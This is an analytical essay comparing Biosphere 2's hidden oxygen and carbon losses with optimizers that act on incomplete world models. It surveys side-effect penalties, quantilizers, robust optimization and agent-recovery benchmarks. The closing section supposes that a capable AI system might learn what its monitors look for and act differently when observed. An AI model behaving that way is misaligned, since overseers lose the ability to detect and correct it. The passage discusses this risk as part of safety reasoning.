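A world model can mislead an optimizer even if the model's errors average out to zero, because the optimizer picks the option with the highest estimate, which tends to be too high. Suppose two designs are both worth 0, and the planner's estimate of each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, independently of the other. The planner picks the design with the higher estimate. That estimate is +1 unless both are low, so it is +1 three times in four and averages 0.5. With ten such designs, the highest estimate is +1 in all but one case in 1,024.

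Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, three options are all worth 0 and the errors in estimating them follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the planner is disappointed by that amount on average. With thirty options, the average disappointment rises to about 2.

The curse weakens when one option really is better than the others, though less than Smith and Winkler first thought. They originally reported an average disappointment of 0.22 when the true values were 1 apart. Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* raises the figure to 0.54, after a consultant alerted them to an error in their simulation model. The planner in this case still picks the best option 73 per cent of the time, so disappointment does not imply a bad choice. The curse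 matters most when the planner compares an uncertain option with one whose value is known, such as leaving things as they are.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian: combine each estimate with what the planner knew beforehand. In the simplest version:

revised estimate = m + [τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m)

Here m is the average value of designs of this type, τ² is the variance of their true values, and σ² is the variance of the errors in the estimates. If the two variances are equal, the planner moves each estimate halfway towards the average, so an estimate of 4 becomes 2 if m is 0.

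The formula would have done little to improve the choice of soil in Biosphere 2, because it corrects random errors, and a process missing from the model causes errors that grow with whatever the optimizer is increasing. Suppose the designers had scored many soils with a model that counted the benefits of organic matter, such as better crops and cleaner air, but left out the steady loss of oxygen. The highest score would probably have gone to a soil very rich in organic matter, where the oxygen loss was greatest. Moving every estimate towards the average by the same proportion would have lowered the designers' expectations, but the same soil would still have ranked first.

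### Adaptive controllers and unmodelled dynamics

Adaptive control systems learn as they run, so they might overcome gaps in their initial model. Engineers have built them since the 1950s, and by the end of the 1970s there were proofs that several designs were stable. The proofs assumed that the engineer knew certain facts about the machine's structure. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed what could happen when that assumption was slightly wrong.

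In their simulations, the controller's model of the machine is:

dy/dt = −y + 2u

The output is y and the control signal is u. The real machine also has a short lag, so that it responds to u only after a fraction of a second. In slow movements the lag is barely noticeable. The controller sets u = kᵣr + kᵧy, where r is the command, and adjusts the two gains, kᵣ and kᵧ, to make the output follow a desired response. If e is the output minus the desired response, the rule for the second gain is:

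dkᵧ/dt = −e × y

This is sensible as long as the model is right, since an output that is too high lowers the gain. Suppose the command is zero and something adds a constant 3 to the measured output. The desired response is also zero, so the error equals the measured output and the rule becomes dkᵧ/dt = −e². A square is never negative, so the gain keeps falling as long as any error remains.

This would be harmless in the controller's model, because such a simple machine stays stable however strong the negative feedback gets. The lag makes the real machine unstable once kᵧ passes about −17. The equations imply that kᵧ takes roughly 800 seconds to get there from its starting value of −0.65. Rohrs and colleagues point out that the time varies inversely with the square of the disturbance, so a disturbance a third as large would take nine times as long to cause the failure. The output looks settled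 for most of that time, much as carbon dioxide in Biosphere 2 held steady in the summer of 1992 while the oxygen fell.

The command could also make the simulated system unstable. When it varied at 16.1 radians per second, or about two and a half cycles per second, the lag delayed corrections so much that they pushed the machine the wrong way. The system remained stable when the command varied half as fast.

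The 1983 report concluded that existing adaptive controllers were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. In the published version, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) softened this, accepting adaptive controllers where engineers had "safety nets", such as a backup controller known to be stable. In an accompanying commentary, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström offered a different explanation. A constant command carries enough information to determine one gain, but the controller was adjusting two, so they could drift. His advice was "don't fit a model to bad data", and he recommended adding informative signals or switching off the adaptation when the data were poor. Rohrs and colleagues agreed that richer signals could help but warned that the system might then tolerate only very small errors in the model.

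Engineers later found ways to prevent the problem. A timeline from IEEE CSS (2021), a society of control engineers, shows that modifications for robustness followed soon after this example and guaranteed safety margins came some decades later. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, gives a solution that keeps the adjustable gains within fixed bounds. It applies to linear systems whose internal states the controller can measure. In the example above, a bound of −10 would have stopped the drift well short of −17.

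To choose that bound, however, an engineer would need a rough idea of how long the unmodelled lag might be. Other methods for partly known systems also require some knowledge of structure. The controller for the waste-water digester works without the reaction rate, but its designer must know what the reaction does. *Generalized Modeling* (Massing and Gross, 2021) reviews a way to analyse stability without a formula for any rate, but the modeller must still list the processes.

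### Penalties for side effects

In the late 2010s, AI researchers proposed adding a side-effect penalty to an agent's objective, to charge it for changes that nobody had asked for. One version, relative reachability, came from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues in 2018. The agent maximizes:

reward − β × d

where d = the average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(current, s))

R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. It equals γⁿ if this takes n steps, with γ slightly below 1, and 0 if s can't be reached from x. The baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The agent therefore loses points for every state that its actions have made harder to reach, and β scales this penalty.

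The penalty ranks the carbon stores in Biosphere 2 sensibly. Suppose s is the state in which a certain amount of carbon dioxide is back in the air, and γ is 0.9. If wetting stored clippings counts as one step, R falls from 1 to 0.9, which contributes 0.1 to d before averaging. If recovering the gas from limestone takes two steps, R falls to 0.81 and the contribution is 0.19. The gas cannot be recovered from carbonated concrete, so R falls to 0 and the contribution is 1.

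But a planner has to calculate R with a world model. In a model without carbonation, no carbon enters the concrete, so the penalty for leaving it bare is zero however large β is. The problem is milder for the scrubber's furnace, where a model that left out the failure of the heating elements would have given a penalty of 0.19 instead of the correct 1.

In 2020, Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a related method, attainable utility preservation. It gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be arbitrary, and a penalty for changing how well it could achieve them:

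penalty = λ × the average over goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could achieve goal i after taking action a in state s. The vertical bars mean that gains in ability count as well as losses, which discourages an agent from acquiring power. But the managers would also have incurred a penalty for sending the oxygen trucks in the rescue of January 1993, because the added oxygen made the crew better able to do almost anything. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it would not have penalized the rescue.

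An agent can also learn Q from experience instead of calculating it from equations. The penalty might then reflect carbonation even if nobody had modelled it. But the experience would have to include the effect, and the short or sunny trials in the Test Module would probably not have shown it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an ideal version in which the robot keeps every omitted attribute exactly as it was. In the example with three goods, it could move from 4, 0 and 5 units to 2, 2 and 5. Proxy and true value would both rise by 0.83, and every later gain in the proxy would also raise true value. They acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot leave a large and unknown set of attributes unchanged. The robot also has to know which of its actions affect those attributes, so this remedy for an incomplete objective depends on a good world model.

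### Limited optimization

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016 as an alternative to choosing the action with the highest score. Let p(a) be the probability that an ordinary, trusted decision-maker would take action a. The quantilizer ranks the actions by estimated score, keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the total probability, and draws one of those at random:

probability of a = p(a) ÷ q if a is in the top fraction, and 0 otherwise

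No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, which gives a limit on any kind of harm:

expected harm ≤ (1 ÷ q) × expected harm from the ordinary decision-maker

This rule is attractive because nobody has to model the harm. If one ordinary choice in a thousand is disastrous for a reason nobody has thought of, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 causes disaster at most 1 per cent of the time. With q at 0.001, the limit is 100 per cent, so the rule gives no protection.

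Builders often leave concrete walls bare, which does no harm in ventilated buildings. In a sealed building like Biosphere 2, most of these walls would have absorbed carbon dioxide, so the expected harm from ordinary choices was high even before any optimization. A quantilizer that imitated ordinary builders would very probably have left the walls bare too. Its guarantee is useful only if ordinary choices are safe in the new setting, and nobody had built anything like Biosphere 2 before.

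Marklund and colleagues analyse a similar rule. Their agent starts from a baseline distribution over policies, P₀, and chooses a new one, P, that maximizes:

λ × (expected proxy score) − KL(P‖P₀)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as P moves away from the baseline. A larger λ lets the agent optimize harder and move further from its starting point. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. If the baseline policies differ in their real value, then however little the designer says about people's preferences, there is some proxy and some λ for which the agent does better than the baseline. In the example with three goods, this means stopping near the even split. The theorem gives no method for finding a suitable λ. It also assumes that the agent knows its environment, so it does not cover cases where the agent's model leaves out a process.

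### Robust optimization

In robust optimization, the planner admits to not knowing which world model is right and chooses the action whose worst result is best:

choose a to maximize the minimum, over all models m in a set 𝓜, of U(m(a))

This would have helped in Biosphere 2 even if every model in 𝓜 had left out carbonation, because carbonation hid the imbalance between respiration and photosynthesis but did not cause it. If the designers had included a model with two cloudy years and very active soil microbes, oxygen would have fallen in that model, and they would have had a reason to use poorer soil or store oxygen. They would also have predicted a dangerous rise in carbon dioxide, which did not happen, and might have built a larger scrubber than they needed. Planning for errors in a model's quantities can give some protection against a missing process if both lead to the same danger.

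The designers could also have allowed for a process without identifying it, by adding an unknown sink, w, to the equation for carbon dioxide:

dCO2/dt = R − P − w, with w anywhere between 0 and W

About 49,000 ppm of carbon dioxide went missing in 475 days, or roughly 100 ppm a day, so a W of 100 would have covered the loss. But before anyone had listed the materials that react with carbon dioxide, there was no good reason to choose 100 rather than 10 or 1,000.

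Setting W very high to be safe would have led the designers to reject every design. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove an extreme version of this. If the robot might do unlimited damage to the omitted attributes for a tiny gain in its score, switching it off immediately has the best worst case, but yields nothing. They call the result unsatisfying and then assume that the robot does not waste resources.

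### Updating the objective during operation

With that assumption, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can get steady improvement from a robot whose proxy is always incomplete. At regular intervals, the person looks at the state of the world and either switches the robot off or gives it a new proxy. The proxy should contain the J attributes with the greatest sensitivity:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

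This sensitivity is the value that people gain from attribute i per extra unit of resources. In the square-root example, it is 1 ÷ (2 × the square root of the amount). At the starting point of 1, 1 and 7 units, the sensitivities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.19, so the proxy should count the first two goods. At the even split, all three are 0.29 and the person should stop the robot. If the robot continued to 4, 4 and 1, the omitted third good would have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the others 0.25, so the next proxy would have to include the third good.

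The guarantee holds only if the robot changes the world slowly relative to the time between checks and the person can see the state of the world at each check. The managers could see the oxygen level but not the carbonate inside the walls, so revising their priorities would not have accounted for the carbonate. They had to revise their model of the world instead.

### Irreversible actions and wrong assumptions in AI agents

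Most of the proposals above were made when researchers tested agents in small simulated grids. AI agents now edit files, change databases and make payments, and researchers have begun to measure what happens when these actions go wrong.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agents' actions into five classes, from reading data to irreversible ones such as messaging outsiders. They set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: someone must have a full record of it, the agent must be able to write it back without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. The crew of Biosphere 2 would have failed the second condition for oxygen, since only the managers could send for the trucks.

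The classifier relies on effects that people have declared in advance and does not "discover all effects", as Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge. It sensibly treats unrecognized actions as irreversible, but this guards only against unknown tools, not unknown effects of familiar ones. Waghmare and Sufi found such an effect in Git, a program that records versions of files. One Git command was labelled fully reversible in a draft, but the documented way to undo it did not restore everything if a merge was pending. In another test, deleting a database table that the agent had created returned the database to exactly its earlier state, but also erased a row added since.

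An agent can also be wrong about what its own action has done. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, gave agents an error message that did not show whether a payment or other change had gone through. An agent that takes the error to mean that nothing happened may pay twice. They tested 16 models with this fault and three other hazards, such as instructions from people other than the user. With all four present, the average pass rate fell from 69.5 to 31.3 per cent. But only part of that drop is evidence about faulty world models. The ambiguous error did the most damage to the weaker models, which lost 34 per cent of the tasks they had otherwise passed, while the stronger ones lost most to other people's instructions.

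Two benchmarks test whether agents can repair the damage. In *UndoBench* (2026), agents completed 83.5 per cent of tasks under normal conditions. When the researchers injected a fault into tasks the agents could otherwise do, the agents recovered in only 46.7 per cent of cases. Making repeated calls harmless raised the recovery rate from 42.8 per cent with naive retries to 53.5 per cent, so designers can improve recovery somewhat by changing the environment without changing the agent.

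In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested how well 12 models recover from errors that agents had made themselves, which usually come without a warning. They restored the situation just after each error and had the models continue from there. GPT-6.1-sol did best, fully recovering in 16 per cent of cases unaided and 27 per cent with a repair plan. Telling most models that an error had occurred, or even where, made almost no difference. Some errors could not be fixed, which lowers these rates, but even when a fix existed, the best model recovered only 54 per cent of the time with a plan. Completing the task was a poor guide to recovery. In one set of simulated apps, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original error, such as a duplicate payment, in place.

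Dokme and colleagues also traced 30 errors step by step to find when repair became impossible. Fourteen were still fixable at the end of the run. For nine others they could identify the exact moment, and each time it was when the agent took the mistaken action. Monitoring could have helped with the fourteen, but only stopping the agent before it acted could have prevented the damage in those nine.

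## Does the lesson carry over to optimizers in general?

Stopping an AI agent before it makes an unfixable error and keeping carbon out of the concrete in a sealed building are similar problems only if the two optimizers are alike in the relevant ways. The argument from one to the other has four premises:

1. The closed-habitat projects acted on world models that omitted important processes.
2. Those omissions, rather than mismanagement or chance, caused the main failures.
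3. The more strongly an optimizer pursues a modelled goal, the more harm an omission does.
4. Other optimizers, including AI systems, are in a similar position.

If all four are true, optimizers in general need monitoring that does not depend on their own world model, and somebody needs to be able to undo their actions.

### Whether Biosphere 2 failed

Nobody disputes that the designers' model left out important processes, but people disagree about whether that made the project a failure. After Columbia University took over the science in 1996, Broecker convened a committee to propose new experiments. That November, Joel Cohen and David Tilman published the committee's observations about the earlier experiments in *Science*. They wrote that about $200 million and almost unlimited outside energy had not produced a closed system that could give eight people adequate food, water and air for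 two years. Zimmer (2019) quotes their conclusion that nobody yet knew how to engineer the services "that natural ecosystems produce for free". Tilman, an ecologist, called the project the boldest attempt ever but a miserable failure, according to Deseret News' *Biosphere's humbling failure hints at nature's mysteries* (1996).

They were right about the air. If the managers had added no oxygen and the average loss had continued, the level would have fallen to about 10.7 per cent by September 1993, equivalent to an altitude of about 6,300 metres, which is higher than any permanent settlement. The charge does not apply to the water, which the crew recycled throughout, and it applies only partly to the food. *Lessons from Biosphere 2* (Nelson, 2018) puts the farm's share of the first crew's diet at 83 per cent. The other 17 per cent is about four months' food, and Zimmer reports that the crew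 ate from a three-month supply stored before the doors closed.

H. T. Odum had already answered similar criticism from the press in *Scales of ecological engineering* (1996), where he complains that journalists treated the project as an Olympic contest in keeping the doors shut. In his view, the managers acted "in the best scientific tradition" when they used data to develop a theory, tested it in simulations and took corrective action. Physics Today's *Lessons learnt from the Biosphere 2 experiment* (2009) quotes Dempster, who called the project "a tremendous success" and pointed to hundreds of published papers.

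Nelson writes that the designers and crew expected surprises. This could be hindsight, but some evidence that they did dates from before the doors closed. A researcher whom Meadows interviewed during construction thought that Biosphere 2 might not work as planned, and was excited because life-threatening mistakes would teach people so much. Shawn Rosenheim, who directed a documentary about the project, reports that its leaders planned fifty successive runs and that its scientists had predicted the loss of up to 70 per cent of species. In 1993, before the first crew came out, Odum's brother Eugene, also an ecologist, wrote that the project would have had some success if the crew emerged alive and healthy. Allen and colleagues quote him in their defence of the project.

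An experiment meant to expose gaps in a model has not failed when it exposes them. But designers who expected dangerous surprises should have stored oxygen for the crew and warned the public. According to Meadows, the company instead encouraged an "absurd expectation that there should be no problems". So Biosphere 2 failed as a demonstration of life support, even though it taught something as an experiment.

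The physicist Tom Murphy thinks no designers could have done better than Biosphere 2's builders, and he would have expected failure even on the fiftieth attempt. In the Do the Math post *Biosphere Theatrics* (October 2025), he argued that only species that have evolved together can form a lasting system. Microbes can evolve over decades and humans over a few hundred thousand years, so he takes a few thousand years as a rough time scale for an ecosystem to adjust. Biosphere 2 needed rescuing after sixteen months, and he adds that it was never sustainable because it lived off its initial stocks from the first day.

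A stock that is being run down may settle at a lower level, so its decline does not prove that the system is doomed. At the rate the microbes were consuming it, the soil's carbon would have lasted about 160 years, and the designers meant some of it to end up in trees. The oxygen would have lasted only about four years at the average rate of loss, but Odum thought that soil respiration was declining. Murphy's argument is persuasive for an unattended copy of Earth that has to last for millennia, but much weaker for a habitat where people make repairs, import what runs short and go home after two years. If he is right about such habitats too, better monitoring would mainly help a crew decide when to leave.

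### Omission, mismanagement or bad luck

The first crew had two unusually cloudy winters, and Zimmer points out that with only one such building, nobody could tell flukes from patterns. The oxygen readings allow a partial test of whether the weather caused the oxygen decline. Even if oxygen had fallen throughout at the slower rate recorded in spring and summer 1992, it would have dropped to about 15 per cent by the end of two years. That summer may also have been cloudier than usual, but bad weather probably sped up the decline without being its main cause.

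Mismanagement is harder to rule out. Macmillan reports that the project overruled advisers who objected to soil rich in organic matter. According to Discover's *Life Under the Bubble*, the builders felt they had "one shot" at supplying a century's nutrients, so they added compost and muck from the bottom of a cattle pond.

Bad management was one way that processes came to be missing from the project's model. Somebody had given the warning, but an organization acts on the model its decision-makers use, and a warning they reject changes that model no more than one they never heard. The concrete is a clearer case of omission, because there is no sign that anyone on the project had considered its uptake of carbon dioxide before the doors closed.

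| Problem | Wrong or missing in the model | Management's part | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling oxygen | How far respiration would exceed photosynthesis | Overruled advice about the soil | Two cloudy winters |
| Missing carbon dioxide | Carbonation | Secrecy may have delayed the explanation | None known |
| Shortage of food | Light levels and pests | Sealed people in without a trial year | Cloudy weather |
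| Loss of public trust | Nothing | Hid deliveries and admitted problems late | A crew member's hand injury, which led to the first delivery |

Before closure, modellers would also have struggled to tell which omissions were important. Odum advises them to lump together anything with an effect of 5 per cent or less. On an average day the concrete's share of the fall in carbon dioxide was barely above that threshold, so a modeller needs to choose a time period before applying the rule.

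### The management conflict

The struggle for control of the project limited what anyone could learn from it, though it did not cause the oxygen loss. Ed Bass, the Texas billionaire who paid for Biosphere 2, commissioned an independent scientific advisory committee. *Out of Control* quotes the committee's July 1992 report, in which the committee recognized two purposes. One was to study the cycles of a closed system, for which people were not essential, and the other was to learn how to keep people alive in one. Zimmer calls the report "blistering" and says the committee criticized vague goals and the crew's lack of scientific expertise. He writes that the whole committee then quit, though by other accounts only some members did.

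Inside, the crew split into two groups of four. Rosenheim describes disputes over how to divide time between research and food, and over whether the crew or Allen should direct the mission. Nelson agrees that power struggles over management made the tensions worse, but stresses that the crew kept working together.

In 1993 Bass brought in Steve Bannon, then an investment banker, because the company was losing a lot of money. The company dismissed Allen and the other leaders in April 1994, a month into the second mission. Days later, two members of the first crew, Abigail Alling and Mark Van Thillo, opened five of the doors from outside and smashed some glass panels. They said they feared for the safety of the people inside.

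The break-in let outside air replace an estimated tenth of the air inside, about as much as the building normally leaked in a year. This meant the mission could no longer claim to be closed, but it can hardly have changed the oxygen level. At the first mission's average rate, oxygen would have fallen by about 0.4 percentage points in that first month, and replacing a tenth of the air would have restored only 0.04 points.

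Rosenheim makes the more serious charge that Allen pressed some of the crew to falsify data. If he did, the project's readings need outside support. The oxygen decline has that support because Severinghaus, an outsider, tested the concrete himself, and the managers had no reason to invent an embarrassing result. The food figures are less secure because, according to Zimmer, staff sent in seeds, vitamins, mouse traps and other supplies twice a month. These were almost certainly too light to affect a mass balance with 12,000 kilograms of missing oxygen, but they weaken the claim that the crew lived on what was inside.

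The loss of data did more lasting damage. Allen and colleagues accused Columbia of denying some of the original researchers access to the computer archives. Zimmer reports Nelson's later complaint that researchers had analysed and published only a small fraction of the readings. The University of Arizona, which now owns the building, told Zimmer that it had never received any historical archives. According to Discover, bad press discouraged the main research agencies from funding work there, and Columbia gave up the facility in 2003. Without the full records or a repeat of the experiment, nobody can say exactly how much of each failure came from the design, the weather or the crew's decisions.

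### Whether stronger optimization did more harm

The builders may not have been optimizing at all. Nelson lists four aims (a laboratory, practice for living in space, new technology and education), and there is no sign that anyone combined them into a score. The designers also gave up some control on purpose by using species-packing, in which competition determined which plants survived. According to Odum, the managers wanted the whole system to organize itself, but they also tried to keep each biome in its intended state by controlling its climate and removing what they regarded as weeds.

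The farm soil is the closest thing to an optimized choice. Meadows writes that the builders mixed in 15 per cent compost and 15 per cent peat to make food grow quickly, but that light, not nutrients, limited the harvest. Beyond some point, then, more organic matter added little or no food while the microbes went on using oxygen. (Her total of 30 per cent organic matter is ten times Broecker's figure for the farm, probably because she was adding up ingredients by volume.)

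A very simple model of Odum's gives a rough test of whether optimizing harder made the omission more harmful. It included a large carbonate store that absorbed carbon dioxide, representing what the designers had left out. The gases reached a steady state with an ordinary amount of organic matter, but oxygen fell when the model had more organic matter, which is what the designers had increased. The omission therefore became dangerous only with the extra organic matter. This is weak support, because Odum already knew what had happened in the building.

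The crew's daily work suggests the opposite. They pruned, weeded, watered and ran the scrubber to hold down carbon dioxide, and *Out of Control* calls them "copilots" who nudged the system whenever it headed for a runaway state. Pursuing low carbon dioxide vigorously helped keep them alive, though Odum points out that the scrubber also removed carbon dioxide that plants could have used to restore oxygen. The second crew pushed food production harder than the first, with better farming and extra lamps, and grew everything they ate.

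The difference lies in the size of the step and the chance to correct it. The builders filled the soil once, before they had any readings from the finished building, whereas the crew made small changes and could see the effect on carbon dioxide within days. Odum recommends incremental changes when managing any ecosystem. Stronger optimization is therefore most dangerous when the chosen action also drives the process missing from the model and nobody measures the result in time to correct it. In the formal work, too, harm is unlimited only under particular conditions.

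### Evidence from forests and rangelands

Ecologists have seen a related pattern in systems far larger than Biosphere 2. Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*, describe what happens when an agency tries to hold one part of an ecosystem steady. For example, putting out every fire in a forest that burns naturally works for years, but fuel builds up until a fire starts that nobody can contain. Steady, moderate grazing on dry rangeland can also leave it more vulnerable to drought.

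In each case the control succeeds at first, but it reduces natural variation, which makes the ecosystem less able to absorb a disturbance. Encouraged by the early success, the agency cuts research and monitoring and concentrates on controlling more efficiently, so it fails to notice the developing change. Holling and Meffe propose a "Golden Rule" that managers should keep the critical types and ranges of natural variation.

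Holling and Meffe's examples are useful evidence independent of Biosphere 2, because they come from different ecosystems over decades. But Holling and Meffe chose them to illustrate a problem, so they cannot show how often control works well. The mechanism also differs. In the forests, successful control hides the danger, whereas in Biosphere 2 the scrubber hid only a small part of the surplus carbon dioxide and the concrete hid most of it by accident.

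Holling and Meffe's evidence does not count against control in general. They say that command and control assumes a problem that is well-bounded, clearly defined, fairly simple and roughly linear. BIOS-3, a steel box with about a dozen crops under lamps that never went off, fit that description better than any forest does, and tight control kept its air breathable for months. Holling and Meffe's Golden Rule is to retain the natural range of variation in an ecosystem, but the BIOS-3 crew could not have applied it to their air, because such variation might have killed them.

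### How similar AI systems are

The ecologists and crew members who wrote about Biosphere 2 drew lessons for Earth and for space habitats. *Half-Earth Socialism*, for example, concludes that people cannot control even modest ecosystems. Applying such lessons to AI is an inference by analogy. In both cases, an optimizer chooses actions by their predicted results, using a model that leaves something out.

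Two works come close to the comparison. *Position Paper* (2025) argues that people should not expect complete alignment or near-total control of AGI agents, meaning AI agents with general abilities like a human's. It argues that the best they can hope for is "bounded alignment", in which an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, as with well-behaved people and trained animals. This puts AI in the position of the ecosystem, not of the designers who managed it.

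Globaia's *Earth is the training distribution* compares AI with the automated monitoring of Earth. Its example is the Antarctic ozone hole, which the British Antarctic Survey detected with its own ground instruments and announced in 1985. NASA's software had flagged its low readings as suspect but kept them, although Globaia writes that the system recorded the hole for nearly a decade and discarded the readings as outliers. The case is still a good example of monitoring that depends on a model, because the system checked each reading against what its designers thought possible.

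One weakness of the analogy is that it rests on few cases, and the best known is famous because it went wrong. *Discover* notes that *Time* put Biosphere 2 on its list of the twentieth century's hundred worst ideas, while few people outside the field have heard of BIOS-3. Even if the four projects were a random sample, one dangerous failure in four would be compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 80 per cent. These projects can show that a well-advised team may miss a dangerous process, but not how often that happens.

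AI developers can collect much better evidence, because they can run the same agent thousands of times, whereas only two of Biosphere 2's fifty planned missions took place. But anything the designers leave out of the test environment will be missing from every run.

AI may also be less likely to miss a problem like the concrete, since one program can draw on both civil engineering and ecology. Linda Leigh, a designer and crew member, gives an example of the reasoning involved. A specialist recommended a species of bat as a pollinator. Each bat would have had to eat twenty large moths a night, and to meet more than a hundred to catch that many. The moths' larvae needed food, and the air handlers would have sucked in the adults. Fine screens would have helped but would have used more electricity than the budget allowed, so the designers gave up the bats and the plants that depended on them.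 An AI system could follow many more such chains of consequences than a team of people.

But a program could not have learned from reading alone how fast the microbes in that particular soil would respire. Engel and Odum knew about the concrete and had data from the building, yet their simulations diverged most from the observations over long periods, when imprecise values for the internal stores mattered most. A program trained on published research would also lack Biosphere 2's unpublished readings.

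Soil and concrete also differ from AI in that they do not resist investigation. The carbon was hidden in the concrete by accident, and a little dye revealed it. A capable AI system might work out what its monitors look for and behave differently when it expects them to look. We can learn little from passive materials about how well monitoring would work on such a system.

The managers of Biosphere 2 are a closer comparison, because they were optimizers who controlled the information about their own performance. Meadows writes that they admitted problems late and reluctantly, sometimes only after reporters had found them, and Zimmer credits a former employee with revealing the scrubber. Monitoring therefore needs to be independent of an optimizer's interests as well as its world model, since even an accurate oxygen sensor is of limited use if the only people who see its readings have a reason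 to keep them secret.

The case for reversible actions depends less on whether an AI system is honest. The builders enriched the soil as heavily as they did partly because they thought they would get no second chance. People who can revise a system later have less reason to settle everything at the start. They can begin with a moderate setting and adjust it as readings come in. This applies to an AI system's objective as well as to a farm's soil, provided the AI system lets its operators change the objective.
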